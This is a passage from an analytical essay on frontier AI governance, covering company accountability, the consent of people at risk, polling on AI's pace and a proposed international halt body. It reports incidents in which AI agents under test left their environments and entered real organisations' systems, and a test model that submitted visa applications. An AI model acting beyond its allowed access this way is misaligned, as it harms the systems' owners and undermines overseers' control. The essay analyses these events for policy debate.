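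| Duties under international law (Druzin and colleagues; Koh and Walton) | Each state, for its own territory | A tribunal, if the state accepts one | Only through the government there | Could give states a reason to create one |
| World citizens' assembly (Landemore and Tang) | Ordinary people from around the world | Governments and developers, by ignoring it | No, but it could expose broken promises | Could set the conditions for a halt |
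| Spreading defences and models (Buterin) | Many developers, users and governments | Nobody, once weights are public | No, but it could limit the damage | Could make a halt less necessary, but also less effective |

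## How far AI companies answer to anyone

National testing, treaties and citizens' assemblies would all be less urgent if AI companies already answered to somebody for the risks they take. According to premise 3 of the argument from the alternative, they have no real accountability to the people at risk. The companies do have directors, shareholders and regulators, and people sue them regularly, so "unaccountable", as critics often shorten the premise, is false if it means that they answer to nobody. Premise 3 depends on whether anyone has all three parts of accountability for catastrophic risk: a standard, information and the power to penalise.

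Accountability also depends on timing, since people at risk would rather have someone who can prevent the harm than someone who can only fine the company afterwards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping it can still change what happens. The paper finds that these powers are divided. Companies build the models and decide when to release them, outside evaluators can examine them and give warnings, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

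### What the companies said and did in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July feared that companies were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People that senior can raise concerns directly with their own boards, but the signers appealed to Washington because they thought competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

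In September, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction while leaving the details open. "None of us can stop alone" is an awkward defence, since a driver who speeds because everyone else is speeding still gets fined. If the companies have no choice, blaming them achieves little and only an outside rule will help. Otherwise, they should answer for what they choose to do.

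OpenAI's conduct suggests that it had some choice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It also describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

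A leading developer can therefore stop, and OpenAI was still among the leaders in December. But eleven days is much shorter than the year or two Buterin has in mind, and probably no developer could stop for that long alone without losing its lead. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

That year's incidents showed how little outsiders could see. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests left their test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that engineers noticed some unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in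 which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Engineers with full access took two months to understand what had happened at OpenAI, and a regulator without that access would have had to wait for the company to tell it.

### Directors, investors and staff

Directors can see more than any outsider, and they can dismiss a chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic they also have some duty to the public, because both are *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a farmer in Peru who thinks they have put his life at risk cannot. Directors can also find it hard to use their power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within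 five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Big pension funds and asset managers have a better reason than most shareholders to fear a catastrophe, because they own part of nearly every large company and could not make up for the loss elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to ask each developer who can stop a project, and to vote their shares based on the answer. But many investors have already funded rapid development. The technology news site The Information estimates that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of them running for years. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public. During a long pause, it might have to keep paying for computing it could not fully use.

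Employees know a great deal but have little formal power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether models are safe, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Both men told outsiders something important, but neither could make his company act on it.

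### Promises to Washington

The American government could penalize the leading developers more heavily than anyone else could, but on safety it has mostly asked them for promises. An executive order in June 2026 gave national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but only if the developers agreed. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

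On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to study the auditor's findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves.

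The White House then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. By mid-October it had told developers to report such behaviour and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the companies accepted their first deadlines. By the end of the month each was to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each was to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for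 finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

This gives the public more information if the companies or the government publish the auditors' findings. But the companies write their own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed at a company running a risk that nobody outside it had accepted. The accord also sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

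The best argument for such promises is that stricter supervision has often started with them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among themselves, examined its members when rumours spread. Legislators later wrote this kind of supervision into law. But the clearing house could expel a bank, which would then have struggled to do business. None of the six AI companies belongs to an association that it would be ruined by leaving.

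State law adds a little accountability. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistle-blowers. It gave incident reporting a legal basis that the accord lacks. But it capped fines at $1 million per violation and let each developer decide what its framework should contain.

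The US government can be much harsher when it wants to, as its export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed. In February the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had publicly done so to an American company, and Anthropic sued. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) praises the company for resisting but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude.

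That episode shows that the government can exert power over developers, but not that it makes them answer to the public for catastrophic risk. The department penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow a use of its AI, not for endangering anyone. A government with this much discretion could also push a developer to take more risk. Chesterman (2026) concludes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states keep formidable powers over companies, markets and key supplies, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

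Regulators also don't always use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years. It never used its strongest measures, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The American government has an extra reason to hesitate, because it sees the leading AI developers as its advantage over China.

### A European law with penalties

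The European Union comes closest to combining a standard, information and a penalty. Elected legislators set the standard in the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A company with computing deals worth hundreds of billions could afford that, so losing European customers is probably the stronger threat.

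The Commission seems willing to use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, because their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation is not yet a penalty, but few other checks on the companies have got even that far on whether they can contain their models.

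Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would put the companies' internal testing beyond the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission could act against an unsafe chatbot on sale in Lyon but not against an experiment in California that went wrong before the model was sold. Even if they are wrong, the Commission's strongest measure is to keep a model out of Europe, so a developer willing to lose European customers could go on training.

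### What a judge could stop

On 12 November four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No regulator had done this. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a judge to stop business practices that break other laws. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. They want to end practices that include AI self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no company had filed a response by 13 November and no court had ruled.

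An order to stop would matter because the courts' usual remedy, compensation for damage, works badly for catastrophic risk. Hugging Face could seek compensation for the break-in, but the people whom a more capable agent might have harmed had no losses to claim for. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 2 percent of the expected damage. Fear of being sued would give it some reason to take care, but far too little.

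The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue at all. They say they have diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms that AI threatens, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled in another case under the same law that diverting resources in this way can be enough to let an organisation sue. If the suit survives, they could demand internal documents that no voluntary pledge obliges a company to reveal. It will be harder to persuade a judge that existing law forbids this work, since no American statute sets how much catastrophic risk a developer may run.

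The nonprofits also quote the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's statement in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI going "really, really badly". It is fair to ask why someone who believes this should be free to continue. But if public warnings become evidence of wrongdoing, executives will have a reason to keep quiet, and everyone else will know less. A victory would also let one judge in San Francisco decide how fast five of the world's leading developers can proceed. The companies could appeal, whereas Buterin's three bodies would not have to allow appeals, but people outside the United States would have no more say over the judge than they have over the companies.

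### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Amodei and Altman have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which could fix much of the information problem. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things, none of which the promised access includes. First, a bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding pay. Second, the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance. Third, the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or demand more capital. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

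Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with disclosure, which a company could manage alone. Each developer would name the person responsible for each major decision and say who could overrule them. It would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each, then after two years the company will have built six models and the team will have checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that build up this way "review debt". They say a company should state beforehand what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, but they do not claim that checking must be faster than building.

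The next stage would be a contract giving a supervisor the right to stop certain actions, such as starting a training run above a set size. All the participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. A company facing an expensive stop could leave, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think the arrangement eventually needs a law. They also admit that supervisors would depend on the companies for expertise, and that many would have worked for one or hope to. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose that they have an interest in companies doing more such reviews.

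This dependence is hard to avoid. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford researchers tracked for 2022. About 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, up from about a fifth two decades ago. A government that wants an independent opinion on a frontier model has to find an expert who doesn't work for the company that built it.

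### Open rules and public authority

Abiri argues that publishing a rule does not make the company that wrote it accountable to the people it affects. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Abiri considers it the most sophisticated document of its kind, but the people it affects cannot change it or stop Anthropic from making exceptions. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not some models built for specialised uses, and the company told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

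Abiri adds that Anthropic consulted the public in 2023, when it invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Roughly half of what they wanted overlapped with the company's own list. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine measures and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri concludes that the company then ignored its own evidence, which is probably too strong, since a document can reflect an experiment without mentioning it. The experiment does show that a company can consult the public with little loss of performance. Anthropic still chose whether to ask, whom to ask (only Americans) and what to do with the answers.

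The same problem affects companies that copy public institutions more closely. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned decisions about which posts the company may remove. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that this kind of procedure can make decisions less arbitrary. It can justify how Meta uses its power over speech, but not why Meta should have that power. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, but fair procedures inside a company equally fail to give it an actual right to rule.

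AI companies can reasonably set rules for matters such as Claude's tone of voice without public authority, just as a newspaper can write its own style guide. That reasoning is a poor defense of their control over decisions that expose other people to a catastrophe, and the published rules leave a gap on those decisions. Anthropic tells its models never to resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for a machine, but it leaves open which person must order the shutdown and who is accountable if nobody does.

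People in most other countries can do little more than read such documents. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that only the rich countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most prominent international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Peru's government could ban a chatbot, but the developer would lose little revenue. The European Union can threaten developers effectively because its market has about 450 million people. How far a developer answers to foreigners therefore depends on how much they spend, even though a poor country can be just as exposed to a catastrophe as a rich one.

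### How much of the charge holds

| Who might hold developers to account | Standard on catastrophic risk | What they can see | Cost they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and investors | Their own judgement, with a public purpose at some companies | Directors can see nearly everything, investors much less | Dismissing executives, voting, withholding money |
| American government | Mostly the companies' own promises | Incident reports, and models if companies agree | Export controls, lost contracts, new laws |
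| European Union | The AI Act, perhaps excluding research | Models that it evaluates | Fines and limits on European sales |
| Courts | General laws about harm and business practices | Internal documents, if a case gets far enough | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Outside evaluators | Mainly the companies' own thresholds | As much as employees, if companies keep their word | Bad publicity |
| People in most other countries | None that they can enforce | What companies publish | Lost sales, usually small |

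Calling AI developers "unaccountable" overstates the case when they have harmed a specific person, broken a law or offended a powerful government. The same may soon be true of containment in Europe, if the European Commission's investigations go ahead and the research exemption does not block them.

The charge holds for the decision in premise 3 about how great a risk of catastrophe to take. No American developer needs outside approval for that risk before it starts a training run. If no catastrophe follows, nobody can penalize the developer for having taken the risk, and if a bad enough one does, no penalty will be of any use. The power to stop a project in time lies with the company's own managers and directors, and with governments and courts, which have yet to use it for this purpose.

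The charge that AI companies answer to no one is also truer in some places than in others. Americans can vote for stricter AI laws, and the European Union already has a stricter law, but Americans and EU residents together make up only about a tenth of the world's population. China's government has a lot of power over Chinese developers but very little over American ones, and most other governments have little power over either.

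Premise 3 could weaken while governments are still negotiating a halt body. The companies and President Trump wrote in their September accord that it might make sense, over time, to turn the accord's steps into law. If Congress did so and gave the auditors the power to stop unsafe training, a halt body justified by comparison with the companies of 2026 would need a new defense. The body's founders would have to show that it still improved on the companies under the new law.

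## Who has consented to the risk, and who would consent to a halt

Premise 3 also includes the claim that developers lack the consent of the people at risk. Häggström (2025), who criticised Bostrom for leaving consent out, gives the plainest version of this complaint in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Any sane passenger would say no, because jumping would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

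Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He sees three differences. The passengers know the odds, while nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes but might also endanger eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asked his passengers first, while Altman had asked few people or none. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The second could instead favor taking the risk, since a passenger who was bleeding to death might beg the driver to jump. The third would still matter in that case, because the driver should ask her before jumping.

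In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. OpenAI has not held such an election.

### How large a gamble

Häggström starts with a hypothetical model whose release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, an average over many imagined releases, since any single release would kill everybody or nobody. He gives the figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can produce absurd advice. Even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

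This kind of calculation also leaves out consent. If the same model were sure to save 10,000 lives, the average would favour releasing it, whatever anyone thought of the risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that such reasoning makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger and exposing someone else to it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2 percent, which for eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths. He reasons that AI might save people from other dangers that threaten humanity.

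Häggström warns developers not to apply a limit like this to each new model separately. If a 2 percent risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* releases without a catastrophe is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below half after 35 releases, at 49.3 percent.

Aaronson meant his limit to cover AI development as a whole, so this does not count against him. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 percent, developers would have to keep the risk from each one to about 0.06 percent, or one chance in 1,700. The assumption that the releases' risks are independent is also questionable. If the danger depends mainly on whether one widely used training method works, surviving the first few releases is evidence that later ones are safer, and the total risk grows more slowly.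 That evidence is weaker if each model is much more capable than the last.

In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, at least five times Aaronson's limit. But a Faust parameter is one person's choice, and people affected by the same decision may choose differently. A grandmother with cancer might accept a 20 percent risk for the chance of a cure, while her healthy granddaughter would refuse a risk of 0.1 percent.

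### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Medicine deals with such differences through *informed consent*. A doctor explains the risks of an operation, and each patient may refuse it for herself. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this does not work for large projects, which go ahead for everyone or for no one. If any affected person can stop a project by refusing, hardly anything will get built. In a town of 10,000 people who each have an independent 99.9 percent chance of agreeing to a new railway, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 22,000. But if refusing does not stop the project, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

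Hansson also objects that nobody can list exactly whom a large project will affect, and that asking for consent to a finished plan keeps people from helping to shape it. For example, a developer that asked the world to approve its next model would still have decided alone what to build.

Häggström also rejects giving everyone a veto. He asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. He would want this even if AI turned out to be safe, because the companies expect AI to transform work and the rest of society.

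A voter on the losing side has not consented in the way a patient does, but a fair election gives her an equal say and the chance to persuade enough people to reverse the result next time. That is usually enough to justify the result to someone who loses a vote about taxes. It is a much weaker justification if the majority has voted for a 5 percent chance of killing her, because there might be no next time. A vote to pause AI is easier to justify to those who lose it, since they can campaign to end the pause, although some seriously ill people might not live to see it end.

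### What a halt would owe

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, looked for a way to restrict risky acts without either a vote or unanimous consent. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. He could not find a natural place to draw the line between banning any risk at all, which would rule out driving, and banning only acts that are certain to cause harm, which would let people play Russian roulette with a stranger's head.

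Nozick's solution is that people may prohibit some risky acts if they compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. Suppose a man has epilepsy and might have a seizure while driving. Others may forbid him to drive, even though he might never have had an accident. But driving is an ordinary activity that is hard to do without, so they must compensate him, perhaps by paying the extra cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette with a stranger, because that is not a normal part of anyone's life. Nozick considers the objection that people either have a right to forbid something, and so need not pay, or have no such right, and so should not forbid it. He answers that they may have the right only if they pay.

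A halt body must first decide which activities are ordinary risks, like driving, and which are like Russian roulette. Translating documents and reading X-rays with AI are ordinary activities that don't make a halt necessary. If Buterin's lock stopped them, the translators and hospitals would have a strong claim to compensation. A company that had knowingly taken a 10 percent risk of killing everyone would have a much weaker claim, at least for the project that created the risk. A developer whose model only might be dangerous falls in between, like a driver with epilepsy.

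Nozick expects the people who gain safety from a prohibition to compensate those who lose from it. If a year's halt cost ordinary users $400 billion, an invented figure, and everyone alive shared the bill, each person would pay about $50. It seems unfair to charge a Peruvian farmer $50 for protection from a danger that companies in California created. Governments could instead raise the money in advance by taxing large training runs. But money could not compensate a patient who died because the halt delayed a medicine.

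Nozick's argument appeals to supporters of a halt body because it allows people to restrain someone without that person's consent. Nozick used it to argue that a state could arise without everyone's agreement. He imagined a powerful private protection agency that forbade outsiders to punish wrongdoers by unreliable methods, and gave the outsiders protection in return. But on his view the agency has no special right to protect people that others lack, so his argument could at most justify a halt without giving the halt body a right to rule.

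### The halt body's own lack of consent

Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether three international bodies may switch off data centres that many of them rely on. If everyone's consent were required, a single refusal could block a halt as well as a new model. The rule would therefore preserve whatever was already happening, so it matters a great deal whether people think building AI or stopping it needs permission.

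Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could not be lifted without "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. The signers did not ask for the same public support before imposing the prohibition. This difference is reasonable, since a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate on her but not to leave her alone. But that reasoning does not cover Buterin's lock, which would switch off AI services that hospitals already use.

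Asking a chatbot to write a cover letter does not imply consent to the risks of a much more powerful model that the company has yet to train, though developers might argue that the public has already consented to AI by using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans uses a chatbot every day, but majorities in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans' use of AI was rising while their views of it were getting worse.

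A person who avoids AI completely is exposed to the same catastrophe as one who uses chatbots all day. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Not everyone uses AI. In a nine-country survey by the pollster Mandate, 65 percent of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, but only 47 percent of Americans and 37 percent of Britons did. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues that people adopt a technology this quickly because they see its uses. That is reasonable. Using AI may not be consent to the risks of the next model, but it is a problem for a halt body because it is good evidence that many people would object to losing the models they have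 now.

With so little actual consent on either side, both might appeal to *hypothetical consent*, which is what people would agree to if asked under good conditions. Estlund's normative consent depends instead on whether refusing would be wrong. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, a buyer who made no offer that day cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday.

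Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious, but only because the patient cannot answer. The world's population can answer, and AI developers have had years to ask. A halt body with a week to act would have a better excuse for guessing what people want, although its founders could have asked beforehand, much as patients can leave instructions before an operation. Well-informed people would probably accept some risk from AI in return for cures, and would probably also want a way to stop it in an emergency. These guesses don't help much, because they don't establish how much risk to accept or show that people would give any particular body the power to halt AI.

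### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can replace some of this guesswork. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 American adults in September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

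Pollsters get different figures when they ask different questions. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, each with a margin of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, carry on at this pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
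| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", carry on, or go faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is American AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

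Quinnipiac found more than twice as much support for stopping as CBS News had found a week earlier. Quinnipiac's mention of safety probably explains much of the gap, because it made the stop temporary and purposeful rather than open-ended. This is mildly encouraging for Buterin's soft pause, which would also be temporary.

People are more worried about superintelligence than about AI in general. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on the same firm's survey of 2,000 adults a year earlier. In that survey, 64 percent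 thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but respondents read about the benefits as well as the dangers.

Most Americans want AI companies to face more regulation than they do now, but they don't want a permanent stop to AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Truthdig therefore goes too far in concluding that the public would probably vote to end AI development.

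Poll answers about who should be in charge of AI depend heavily on the options offered. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) put international scientific organisations first, followed by national regulators and independent scientists, with the companies developing AI fourth. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News found American voters split between the technology industry itself (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), with only 11 percent choosing the president. The first result suggests some support for a halt body, though respondents may have imagined scientists writing reports rather than officials shutting down data centres.

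### Opinion outside the United States

The best international evidence comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

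Overall, people preferred safety to innovation, governments to firms, and international rules to national ones. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either who wrote the rules or whether the rules were international. The preference for government did not hold in every country. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms write the rules.

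The national differences matter even more for international control, because a halt body would most need the cooperation of China and the United States. Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international control, but the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. However, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so the Chinese preference for national rules does not mean that most Chinese people would reject an international body.

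A halt body's legitimacy would also depend on which governments seemed to control it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults in other countries, 25 countries in all, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives a median of 55 percent for people's own country. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* gives medians of 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A halt body that looked like an American or Chinese project would probably start with much less trust than one that didn't. Trust in a person's own country ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece, so leaving national governments to order each halt would reassure Indians far more than Greeks.

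People in many other countries also view AI itself more favourably than Americans do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that majorities in most of them think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, with Southeast Asians the most optimistic. Many others are undecided. In Mandate's survey, between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

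### Why a poll is not a permission

These surveys measure part of what a halt body would need for perceived legitimacy. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences. The surveys also make it hard for American developers to claim that the public is happy with their pace. But popularity does not give a halt body the right to rule, because survey respondents express a view without deciding anything or accepting a duty to obey the result.

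None of these polls described a body that could cut off 90 percent or more of the world's AI computing. People who want AI to slow down might reject that body if they learned that a cutoff could affect their hospital or result from one official's mistake. Some answers may also be close to guesses. When Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer, 16 percent chose it. A campaign before a real vote would give people time to hear both sides and change their minds.

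The American elections of November 2026 were a small step towards the vote that Häggström wants. Democrats attacked President Trump's resistance to AI regulation during the campaign, and they won both houses of Congress. But Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by an advocacy group. AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Someone who voted Democratic because of rising rents did not approve or reject any level of AI risk, and people outside the United States could not vote.

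## Whose mistakes would be worse

People who had voted for a halt body could still regret it if the body made worse mistakes than the companies. Premise 4 of the argument from the alternative is that even a flawed halt body would do better than developers deciding for themselves. Both the body and the companies could allow dangerous AI or stop safe AI, so the comparison depends on how often each would make these two mistakes and how much harm would result.

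A global catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who stood to gain little from AI, while a needless halt would mostly harm people who would have benefited from it. Most of them would recover once computing resumed, except any patients who died because of the halt.

Incentives will also probably lead developers to go ahead too often and a halt body to halt too often. A developer that stops loses revenue, while one that continues shares the danger with everyone else. The public would blame an official who allowed a catastrophe, but nobody could identify the patients who died because her halt delayed a treatment. Medicines regulators face similar pressure, since a harmful drug has identifiable victims and a delayed one usually doesn't.

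### One mistake among many deciders

Even without those incentives, it matters how many people can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on her own judgement of the common good. The *unilateralist's curse* is that the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. For example, many Australians could have introduced wild rabbits, but in 1859 Thomas Austin decided that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants became the country's most hated pests.

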